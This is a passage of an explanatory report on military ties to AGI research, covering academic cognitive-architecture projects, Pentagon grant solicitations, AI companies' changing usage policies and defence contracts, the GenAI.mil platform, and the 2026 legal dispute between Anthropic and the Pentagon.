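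Ron Sun's CLARION project at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute tries to combine many ideas about the mind in one model. On its homepage, the project thanks the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Institute. Leabra, led by Randall O'Reilly, models thought from the level of nerve cells upwards, and O'Reilly's group reports funding from the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Lab. Both projects say they aim to explain a wide range of mental abilities, and Fitzgerald and colleagues mention no weapon or other military product in connection with either.

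The Army, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Office of Naval Research funded Sigma, at the University of Southern California. Rosenbloom wants a single architecture that can support "virtual humans" and perhaps robots and a new theory of human thought. An army might like virtual humans because soldiers could practise on them, but the same software could play a patient or a customer.

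Icarus had the most varied funders. Langley's group acknowledged DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the Naval Research Lab, as well as the civilian National Science Foundation. Earlier money had come from the Air Force, NASA and the research arm of the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. The project studied how an agent perceives and acts in physical surroundings, which interests anyone who wants a machine to drive, fly or explore. The range of funders suggests that Langley had a research programme and looked for money wherever it was available. The 2020 survey does not repeat the evidence for a military tie at SNePS, so it is unclear whether the tie involved funding and, if so, what the funding paid for.

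Some of these research programmes have continued well past the second survey. Soar's list of publications runs into 2026 and includes a paper by Rosenbloom, John Laird of Soar and two colleagues in the proceedings of the 2025 AGI conference.

### Work with a practical use

Fitzgerald and colleagues describe the military ties as mainly basic scientific research, with two main exceptions, Cyc and Soar. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, sells the system's common-sense knowledge to businesses and government. Its $25 million contract was for analyzing terrorism, which is intelligence work for a specific customer.

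Cyc's place in the count is doubtful. Kotseruba and colleagues point out that no claims about general intelligence are made for Cyc, although an earlier survey had presented it as an AGI architecture. Without Cyc, the count would be nine of 69 projects (13%) in 2017 and eight of 71 (11%) in 2020. The percentages would barely change, but the count would lose one of its clearest cases of practical military work.

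The evidence of military involvement in Soar comes from its spin-off company, SoarTech, which lists research laboratories of the Army, Navy and Air Force among its customers, along with DARPA and the civilian Department of Transportation. Fitzgerald and colleagues judged its military products to be largely tactical, meaning they would improve what armed forces already do rather than transform warfare. The university project has the much more abstract purpose of approximating "complete rationality" and reproducing the full set of human mental abilities. Laird's research began in the early 1980s and produced a general architecture that a company could later sell to the military. The case shows that basic research can end up in military products whatever the researchers intended.

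LIDA arguably belongs with these exceptions. Its military tie is IDA, an earlier program that the US Navy used to assign jobs. The navy's personnel research organisation helped fund IDA, so the navy was paying for a tool that it then used. This was an application, though a peaceful one that any large employer might want.

That leaves four projects in 2020 whose known military ties involved only research: ACT-R, CLARION, Leabra and Sigma. All four had military grants, and ACT-R's website also listed several military laboratories and the US Military Academy among its past or present collaborators. Cyc, Soar and LIDA had each been put to at least one practical military use. The nine projects were therefore "mostly basic research" only if the two Chinese projects also count as basic research.

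### Singapore and China

DSO-CA was the only project on either list inside a defence organisation. DSO National Laboratories is Singapore's main defence research agency, and Ng's group there designed a cognitive architecture that models how the human brain processes information. It resembled LIDA and OpenCog, an open-source project led by Ben Goertzel. In 2017, then, a state defence laboratory was doing its own AGI research, which is a much closer connection than a grant to a university. By 2020 no project on the list had a connection of this kind, which the fall from ten to nine does not show.

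Ng moved to Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which develops technology for the Ministry of Home Affairs, and continued to publish on AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no information that the agency was developing AGI.

The Chinese ties look weaker. The China Brain Project studies the brain and tries to design computers that work in similar ways. Its partners include Peking and Tsinghua universities and the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. Mu-Ming Poo, who leads the project, says its goals are to understand the neural basis of human thought and to reduce the burden of brain disorders. The academy could easily have joined for the second goal without any interest in AI. But Poo also expects lessons from the brain to lead to "more general machine intelligence", so the academy's interest could be wider.

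RCBII's tie is a single research paper that its staff wrote with people from the same academy. This evidence is weak even by the survey's own standards. Fitzgerald and colleagues generally did not count co-authorship when identifying a project's partners, because AI researchers write papers with so many people. They list RCBII as having no partners but code it "yes" for military ties, because any connection counts as a tie. Under the stricter test used for partners, RCBII would have stayed "unspecified", and the total for 2020 would have been eight.

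### Who set the agenda?

Fitzgerald and colleagues also argued that the projects and their host institutions, not the militaries, mainly determined what the research was for. Their evidence comes from the projects' stated goals. Eight of the nine projects with military ties stated an "intellectualist" goal, meaning the pursuit of knowledge, compared with only 18 of the 63 other projects. The ninth, Cyc, had the stated goal of helping people avoid biases and think better. No project in the survey stated military advantage as its goal.

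The result of eight out of nine supports the authors' interpretation less than it seems to, because university researchers tend to say they are pursuing knowledge whoever pays them. Six of the nine academic projects without an identified military tie also stated intellectualist goals. The result may therefore show little more than that most of the projects with ties had academic hosts, as Fitzgerald and colleagues partly acknowledge.

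The coding rules also excluded funders' goals, because the researchers considered only explicit statements by a project and its team and disregarded what related organisations said. If a navy had funded a theory of attention to get better sonar operators, and the professor had described the project as a study of attention, the survey would have recorded only the professor's goal. Soar is a partial example, since it is coded as intellectualist even though half of the project, as the researchers defined it, is a company that advertises military products.

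Stated goals were a poor guide to motives elsewhere in the survey too. Only three of the 45 projects at companies said they wanted to make a profit, and Fitzgerald and colleagues reasonably concluded that many more probably did. A survey that relies on stated goals could therefore also miss a military purpose in a university laboratory.

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) approached the question from the funder's side by examining the Pentagon's solicitations for research grants. They downloaded 46,175 solicitations from grants.gov, the US government's public grants database, and kept the 9,292 that came from the Pentagon. Discarding files that weren't PDFs left 7,187 documents, dating from late 2007 to late 2023.

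There were too many documents to read closely, so the researchers used software to find the interesting ones. They built a search engine for words, dates and agencies. They also grouped notices whose titles differed by only a few characters, which revealed funding programmes that the Pentagon repeats at intervals. They then fitted a topic model, a statistical method that sorts text into themes by which words tend to appear together, and settled on 40 themes. After that, they read and interpreted selected notices, but said they were not trying to measure how common each kind was.

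Their main finding is that the Pentagon's calls for basic research often refer to war. In its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, the Pentagon asks in bold type for ambitious "blue sky" research. It quotes its own definition of basic research as study without specific applications in mind, and then requires the work to be "related to long-term national security needs". One suggested area is neural activity, where research might lead to devices that connect soldiers' brains to future AI agents. In another call, to historically Black colleges and universities, the Army Research Office seeks research on remote sensing with lasers and mentions field artillery targeting as a possible use.

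Some funding calls let projects move directly from basic to applied research. A programme on the "Internet of Battlefield Things", meaning networks of connected military devices, funds its core as basic research and offers applied funding as an extension. An AI call from the Office of Naval Research covers both kinds of research and includes training environments that test a fighter's skill. The Office is also the agency that appears most often as a backer of the academic AGI projects.

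Widder and colleagues argue that such calls enlist academics in military aims. Researchers who want the money have to describe their problems in terms of the Pentagon's needs, and may come to think in those terms over time. The label "basic" also lets them regard their work as unconnected to killing. A debate at Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science shows how far such distinctions can stretch. The school classed Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as "non-weapons" research because the university itself had not put weapons on it.

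The amounts of money make this kind of influence plausible. In 2022 the Pentagon accounted for 41.2% of all federal spending on research and development. Less than 10% of the Pentagon's portion went to basic and applied research. Basic research received about a third as much as applied, which was less than 2.5% of the Pentagon's research and development budget. But Pentagon money can still be a large part of a university's research funding. Carnegie Mellon, the home of ACT-R, gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon.

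Still, solicitations do not show what researchers did with the money. Many applicants presumably write a paragraph about national security and then do the research they had already planned. Officials may mention the battlefield mainly to justify the spending to their superiors. Widder and colleagues chose examples that reveal the Pentagon's aims, so the examples do not show how many basic research grants had a serious military purpose. The collection also covers AI and neighbouring fields in general, and most of the research it describes has nothing to do with AGI.

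Better evidence that funders can redirect a field comes from earlier work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Widder and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gururaja and others, which found that the Pentagon's move from patient funding to measured performance on standard tests had changed the field's course and culture. This affected what researchers did without requiring any of them to adopt a military goal. DARPA has also asked directly for work close to AGI. A George Mason University project in 2006 and 2007 was titled "Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture (DARPA BICA)". BICA stands for biologically inspired cognitive architectures, the name of both the DARPA programme and the research field.

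The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe what researchers said they wanted, Widder and colleagues describe what a funder said it wanted, and a single grant can serve both. Widder and colleagues call the enlistment mutual because the Pentagon also adapts its funding calls to what academics find promising. The most plausible explanation for the university ties is that psychologists and computer scientists pursued their own long-standing theories of the mind, and military agencies funded them because some of the results might be useful to the military. The survey's data fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if the agencies had quietly steered the choice of problems.

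Telling these possibilities apart would require the grant proposals and progress reports, which neither study examined. For ACT-R, for example, these records might show whether Anderson's team took up a problem because the navy asked about it, or whether the navy agreed to fund a problem the team had already chosen.

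## When did the companies building general AI start working with militaries?

In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found no military ties at OpenAI or DeepMind. By September 2026, up to two million people a week were using a Pentagon website that offers models from both. Most of this change came after January 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each relaxed their rules on military use, then partnered with a defence contractor, and then signed an agreement with the Pentagon.

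Some ties are older. Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven until its staff protested in 2018. Microsoft, a major defence contractor, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by January 2024 and was reselling its software. But the companies had little general-purpose AI to offer militaries before ChatGPT appeared, and some had rules against offering it.

### Four companies change their rules

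Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited any "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new policy left out "military and warfare" but prohibited using the service to "harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI did not announce the change, and The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) drew attention to it.

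Taken literally, the old rule would have stopped an army from using ChatGPT even for payroll. It is unclear how much the rule mattered in practice, because OpenAI had declined in 2023 to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and American military staff already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and also wanted to pursue certain "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA. OpenAI therefore already had a project with a military research agency in mind when it dropped the ban.

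Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety specialist then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new policy put legal compliance ahead of safety, since much of what armies do is legal. OpenAI's later wording fits that reading. Two years after the company dropped its ban on "military and warfare", its *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the models it supplies to the Pentagon as "supporting all lawful uses".

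Anthropic kept its general policy but wrote exceptions into contracts. In mid-2024, it announced that carefully selected agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Its examples of such analysis were fighting human trafficking, uncovering covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious hacking and "the design or use of weapons" still applied.

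By March 2026 the wording had become more general. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the safeguards adequate. Foreign intelligence analysis is still the only example of a permitted use, and domestic surveillance is now listed among the uses that remain forbidden. Both versions cover only models that Anthropic places at level 2 on its risk scale, so they are a poor guide to what a contract for a stronger model allows.

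Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. Anyone can download Llama, so Meta has less control over its use than OpenAI has over ChatGPT. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the decision in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* and named 14 partners, including the arms maker Lockheed Martin and the consultancy Deloitte. Some of the planned uses were routine. Oracle, for example, was building a tool to condense aircraft maintenance documents for technicians. Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models, was working on something much closer to fighting. It was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

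Google's old rule was narrower than OpenAI's. In 2018, Google promised not to build weapons or any other technology mainly meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". But it said in the same announcement that it would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

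On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its list of things it would not build. Google's *Responsible AI* replaces the list with broad aims for innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Google still promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also calls on democracies and like-minded companies to create AI that "supports national security".

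James Manyika of Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote that post. They describe AGI as "coming into sharper focus" but do not connect it with the end of the weapons pledge. Because Hassabis co-wrote the post, it is hard to treat the new military policy as a matter for Google alone.

### The contracts of 2025

AI companies began working with militaries through defence contractors. Late in 2024, Anthropic said it would supply its models to American defence and intelligence agencies together with Amazon and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces (Newsio, 2025). In December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons. These partnerships are attractive because a contractor like Palantir already has staff with security clearances and software running on secret networks, and a young AI company might need years to build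 up either.

On 16 June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI its own agreement, the first with the company to appear on the department's website. A month later CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's AI office, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each worth up to $200 million. It wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of just answering a question. An official compared the agents to virtual personal assistants that could take over mundane tasks, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

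The Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). OpenAI and its customer described the agreement differently. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) gives its purpose as addressing national security challenges "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI (2025) wrote of transforming "administrative operations", with examples such as health care for military families, purchasing data and cyber defence. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a prototype that sorts documents for a procurement office could also sort them for a headquarters at war. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's announcement would not learn that the agreement included warfighting.

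Newspapers reported four contracts of $200 million each. For OpenAI, that figure was a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed $1,999,998, or 1% of it, at the time of the award. Little had changed by the end of March 2026, according to HigherGov, a company that collects federal award data. The Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar. HigherGov's record for Anthropic, as of August 2025, shows the same initial commitment.

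OpenAI claimed annual revenue of about $10 billion when it won the award, which is the best-known contract between the American military and an AGI company. Breaking Defense calculated that the full $200 million would equal 2% of that revenue. For at least the first nine months, the sum actually committed was 0.02% of it, or about as much as a few university grants. The Pentagon may well have paid OpenAI more by other routes, including resellers and classified contracts. Even before GenAI.mil existed, some commands could use commercial models through an Army service that ran on software from another company, Ask Sage.

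### What a supplier does

If a logistics command wanted an agent to read repair reports and order spare parts, the AI company's engineers would first get their model running on computers that the military trusts with its data. They would connect the model to the command's records and perhaps fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, on those records. They would then test whether it orders the right parts and hand over a working prototype. Nearly all of the system's general ability would come from the model the company had already trained for general use.

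Anthropic promised to look for places where frontier AI could help the Pentagon most and to build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". It also promised to help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and to exchange performance data and feedback with the department. OpenAI says it offers government customers hands-on support and a look at "what's coming next" so that they can plan ahead.

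This money is officially for research, but the work is mostly adaptation. The $2 million for OpenAI came from the Pentagon's budget for research, development, test and evaluation. The legal form is a prototype other transaction agreement, which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a flexible way to fund research and development without all the rules that govern ordinary contracts. The Pentagon pays to find out what existing models can do for it, and $2 million is a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model.

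Custom models are the part of the business closest to military research on general AI. Anthropic has built the Claude Gov models for national security customers, and OpenAI offers custom national security models "on a limited basis". Neither announcement explains how much these models differ from the commercial versions. If a customer's needs led a company to change how it trains its main models, the military would have some influence over the direction of the research. A version that merely refuses fewer questions about intelligence reports would be much weaker evidence of such influence.

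Military use could also influence AI development through data, because companies can improve their models by studying how people use them. OpenAI says it does not use data from GenAI.mil to train or improve its public or commercial models. This policy protects military secrets, and it means two million military users do not directly help OpenAI build a more general AI.

The Pentagon may want advice about future models as well as present ones. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, an opinion essay hostile to the companies' military work, quotes contract wording about forecasting the risks of "near-frontier AI models" to avoid strategic surprise. If the quotation is accurate, that work includes a little planning for more capable AI. Anthropic's own account of the work also mentions risk forecasting, but in connection with adversaries' uses of AI.

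### A chatbot for three million people

Most military staff who use frontier models do so through GenAI.mil, which opened on 9 December 2025. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) presents it as a step towards an "AI-first" workforce. At first, its only commercial model was Gemini for Government, which Google Cloud (2025) offered to three million civilian and military personnel. The site is cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information, so a clerk can upload a non-public draft contract but not a secret war plan.

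GenAI.mil grew fast. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported over a million unique users after two months. The department's figure was 1.3 million by May 2026 and almost 1.7 million by the start of July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. In September, Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, said that up to two million people a week were using it, MeriTalk reported. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a slightly higher figure from the same week. Stanley said the whole department had "maybe 80,000" AI users before the launch.

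The earlier figures appear to count everyone who had ever used the site, while those from September count the users in one week. This change makes the growth more impressive, because two million weekly users would be about two-thirds of the workforce. But Lopez recalls in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that defence secretary Pete Hegseth told staff at the launch that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day", so some of the logins must be from people following his instruction.

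User counts also don't reveal how heavily people use the site. By May, the department's 1.3 million users had entered "tens of millions" of prompts. Even if that meant 99 million, it would be an average of fewer than four prompts per user per week since December. An office worker who relies on a chatbot can easily get through that many before lunch. (The average probably hides a minority of heavy users and a great many people who tried it once.)

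Much of the work is paperwork. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) quotes an account from Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon science official, of a team too short-staffed to write a report for Congress. Glassman told them to use GenAI.mil, and a week later they called the result their best report in five years. Other uses are closer to operations. Glassman said the Pentagon had deployed 100,000 agents built on the platform to handle a heavier workload during the conflict in Iran. A task force also placed technical experts with the 82nd Airborne Division to speed up its work.

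The Air Force also decided to phase out NIPRGPT, a chatbot service that the Air Force Research Laboratory had developed, in favour of GenAI.mil. This is a small case of an armed service switching from building software to buying it, as one would expect if the companies' products were improving faster than a military laboratory could match.

ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon had also planned to include Claude, until a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. The Pentagon recommended its version of ChatGPT, ChatGPT Mil, for "document-heavy unclassified work" such as planning, policy, logistics and administration.

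OpenAI and the Pentagon had announced the plan in February, so it took more than six months to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a website that already existed. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI official still expected to have it running by early July. OpenAI needed a version of its chatbot that the Pentagon would approve for controlled information, rather than a new kind of AI. One defence official told Nextgov that staff should be able to choose between tools, and liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text.

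### Models on secret networks

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). By February 2026, agencies were using Claude for work that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called "mission-critical", including intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation.

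OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, at the end of the week when Anthropic's relationship with the department broke down. Fortune (2026) reports that a few hours before announcing the agreement, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was willing to let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", a layered set of safeguards. Around the same time, xAI made a deal for Grok to run on classified systems.

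Such arrangements became the norm on 1 May 2026, when the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA. SpaceX was included because it had taken over xAI. Oracle joined a few hours later, so early news reports list seven companies and the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight. The agreements cover networks that hold secret data (Impact Level 6) and the most highly classified systems, semi-officially called Impact Level 7. The companies are to provide their AI for "lawful operational use".

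The department loosely calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but some supply the models and others mainly supply the computers that run them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and Oracle also sells cloud computing. The agreements therefore do not mean that eight different frontier models are now in use on secret networks.

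The announcement was also partly a statement of intent. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports, citing a Pentagon spokesperson, that some companies were still finalising the details. The Pentagon did not disclose when the models would be available or how much, "if anything", it was paying. Michael described using many suppliers as a lesson from the dispute with Anthropic, saying that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

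The agreements still matter more to the question of military involvement than GenAI.mil, which has far more users. The department wants to use the models on secret networks to help it combine data, understand what is happening on a battlefield and make decisions. These are fully military tasks, and outsiders will find it much harder to learn how well the models perform them. But the companies trained the models for the general market, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the Pentagon set the goals of that training.

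### Recounting the 2020 projects

The calculation below, which is not from Fitzgerald and colleagues, illustrates how much these deals would have changed the results of their 2020 survey. It keeps nearly all of their list of 72 projects as it was, but applies their "any connection" rule to the large companies as they stood in late 2026.

OpenAI now clearly counts as having military ties, since it has taken Pentagon money and works with DARPA. DeepMind now counts too, because the armed forces use Gemini, which it develops. Reclassifying both would raise the number of projects with military ties from nine to eleven.

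Meta and Microsoft are less clear cases. The project listed for Meta in 2020 was CommAI, a research project, but defence contractors use Llama. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not treat Google's contracts as military ties for DeepMind when the two seemed unrelated, and the same reasoning would leave CommAI "unspecified". Microsoft has military ties as a company, but its role in the 2026 agreements is mainly to provide infrastructure. Counting either company means treating the whole company as the AGI project.

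| Projects counted | With military ties | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2020 result | 9 | 72 | 12.5% |
| OpenAI and DeepMind changed to "yes" | 11 | 72 | 15% |
| Meta and Microsoft also counted as "yes" | 13 | 72 or 73 | 18% |
| Anthropic and xAI also added to the list | 15 | 74 or 75 | 20% |

(The totals vary by one because Microsoft's AGI research could be treated as part of the 2020 list or as a new entry. The rounded shares are the same either way.)

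Little has changed by number of projects. Even by the broadest count, four in five projects have no identified military tie, because the list includes many small companies and GitHub projects that have not attracted military attention.

The picture is very different when projects are measured by size. None of the survey's four large projects had an identified military tie in 2020, but two of them, OpenAI and DeepMind, now do. The nine projects with ties in 2020 employed perhaps 90 to 200 people in total. Adding OpenAI and DeepMind at 100 people each, the minimum for the survey's highest size band, would bring the total to between 290 and 400. If each instead had 3,000 staff, the two would account for about 97% or more of everyone working at a project with a military tie. Most of those people presumably never work on a military contract, but the same was true of some of the university researchers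 the survey counted.

This update re-examines only a handful of famous companies, where new military ties are easiest to find, so it is not a third survey in the series. It does not check whether the other projects still exist or whether their old military grants have run out. The Human Brain Project, one of the four large projects, was due to end in 2023. Anthropic and xAI did not exist in 2020, and adding them without looking for other newcomers biases the share of projects with military ties upwards. Hundreds of small AI companies have also appeared since then, and a full search that included them might well lower the share.

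The "any connection" rule has also become less useful. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot to everyone will eventually sell it to an army, so the rule now picks out commercial success as much as military interest. A new survey would need to record separately whether a military had bought a product, paid to adapt one or funded the underlying research. On the public evidence, a military has bought OpenAI's products and paid to adapt them, but it is doubtful whether one has funded the underlying research.

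### Reasons and objections

The companies mostly explain their military work by citing rivalry between states. Amodei wrote of the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". Google argued in a 2025 post that democracies should lead in AI. Clegg warned that China and other competitors were racing to build their own open models, and he wanted the world to adopt an American standard instead. Altman said at a university event in April 2025 that OpenAI was proud to, and really wanted to, "engage in national security areas". OpenAI has also argued that taking part lets it help shape the technical norms for how governments use AI.

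The companies hardly mention profit in these statements. The sums that the Pentagon has publicly committed are too small to have attracted them on their own, but a customer with three million staff could become valuable later, and so could the goodwill of the government that regulates the industry. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) points out that Google changed its principles a few weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration, though the timing doesn't prove anything about Google's motives. The companies may sincerely believe their arguments about democracy and also have other reasons that they prefer not to make public.

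Some critics say the new rules are too vague. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought it was unclear how OpenAI would enforce its 2024 policy. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) makes a similar complaint about Google, as does a letter to the company from Senator Markey's office. The complaint is fair, because anyone could test Google's old promise against a particular contract by asking whether the product was mainly meant to injure people, while a promise to weigh benefits against risks is much harder to break when Google itself judges the balance.

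OpenAI's policy still prohibited weapons in 2024, but Lucy Suchman, who co-wrote the study of Pentagon grant solicitations, expected the company to support military operations while maintaining that it had nothing to do with weapons. Suchman called that position disingenuous, because a weapon depends on the command systems around it. A model that helps a headquarters choose between targets would be part of an attack even if a person fired the missile. The argument is persuasive for targeting and planning but weaker for travel forms, unless one thinks that any help to an army contributes to killing.

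Khlaaf's main concern is reliability. Language models make factual errors, and Khlaaf warned in 2024 that using them in war would lead to imprecise operations and more civilian casualties. In a later article on the AI Now Institute's website, Khlaaf criticised the Pentagon's frontier AI projects for treating commercial use as a sign that the models were ready. Military and safety-critical systems have traditionally needed an independent assessment of the maker's claims, while some research and development contracts can go ahead without one. The lack of an assessment matters more on classified networks than on GenAI.mil, where a bad summary usually wastes a few hours of someone's time.

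Staff at these companies have resisted military work with mixed success. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, and dozens resigned the following month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google then published its weapons pledge and did not renew the contract. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that in early 2026 tech workers publicly supported Anthropic's limits on military use and urged Amazon and Microsoft to adopt the same position. About two months later, both companies were on the Pentagon's list for classified networks.

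## What happened when a company set limits on military use?

Anthropic was missing from the Pentagon's May 2026 list because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target and fires without a human decision. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" instead of just buying from other companies. It had never before applied that label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The lawsuits that followed made emails, memos and contract terms public, so outsiders can check them.

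### From paper limits to an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the history. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited the two disputed uses, but Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing it. While these limits were in force, a Pentagon security agency vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work.

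In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Michael, exchanged emails and draft wording from 4 December to 4 March.

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be so grave. He objected to surveillance on the grounds that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Better models might resolve the concern about reliability, but they would probably strengthen the one about surveillance.

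On 9 January Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. The same month American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, reportedly using Claude. Michael later said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation as the Maduro raid, based on media reports in the court record. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and Michael did not point to any attempt to stop it.

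Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Lin pointed out that the first threat implies the company is a danger, while the second implies it is essential.

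Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth went further and barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### What the designation did

A supply-chain risk designation lets a department exclude a supplier because someone might tamper with its product. The usual concern is that a foreign firm will hide a backdoor in a product such as a network router. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws with similar wording but differences that later mattered.

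| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
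| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The formal orders were much narrower than Hegseth's post. They required Pentagon units to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Contractors could still use it for everything else, as Amodei stressed to customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

The commercial damage extended beyond what the orders covered. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began dropping Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

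Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and Trump's and Hegseth's directives on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the court, which weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. Anthropic could therefore work for the rest of the government but not for the Pentagon.

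### Why two courts disagreed

Lin's final ruling in August rested largely on how little the government had written down. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. In it, Michael warned of backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a battle. The government later backed away from that claim, because a delivered model does not change and Anthropic cannot access it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

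The remaining reason was "trust". According to the memo, Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that Anthropic should have had a hearing first and that it did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, with new contract wording. He wrote, "I think we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

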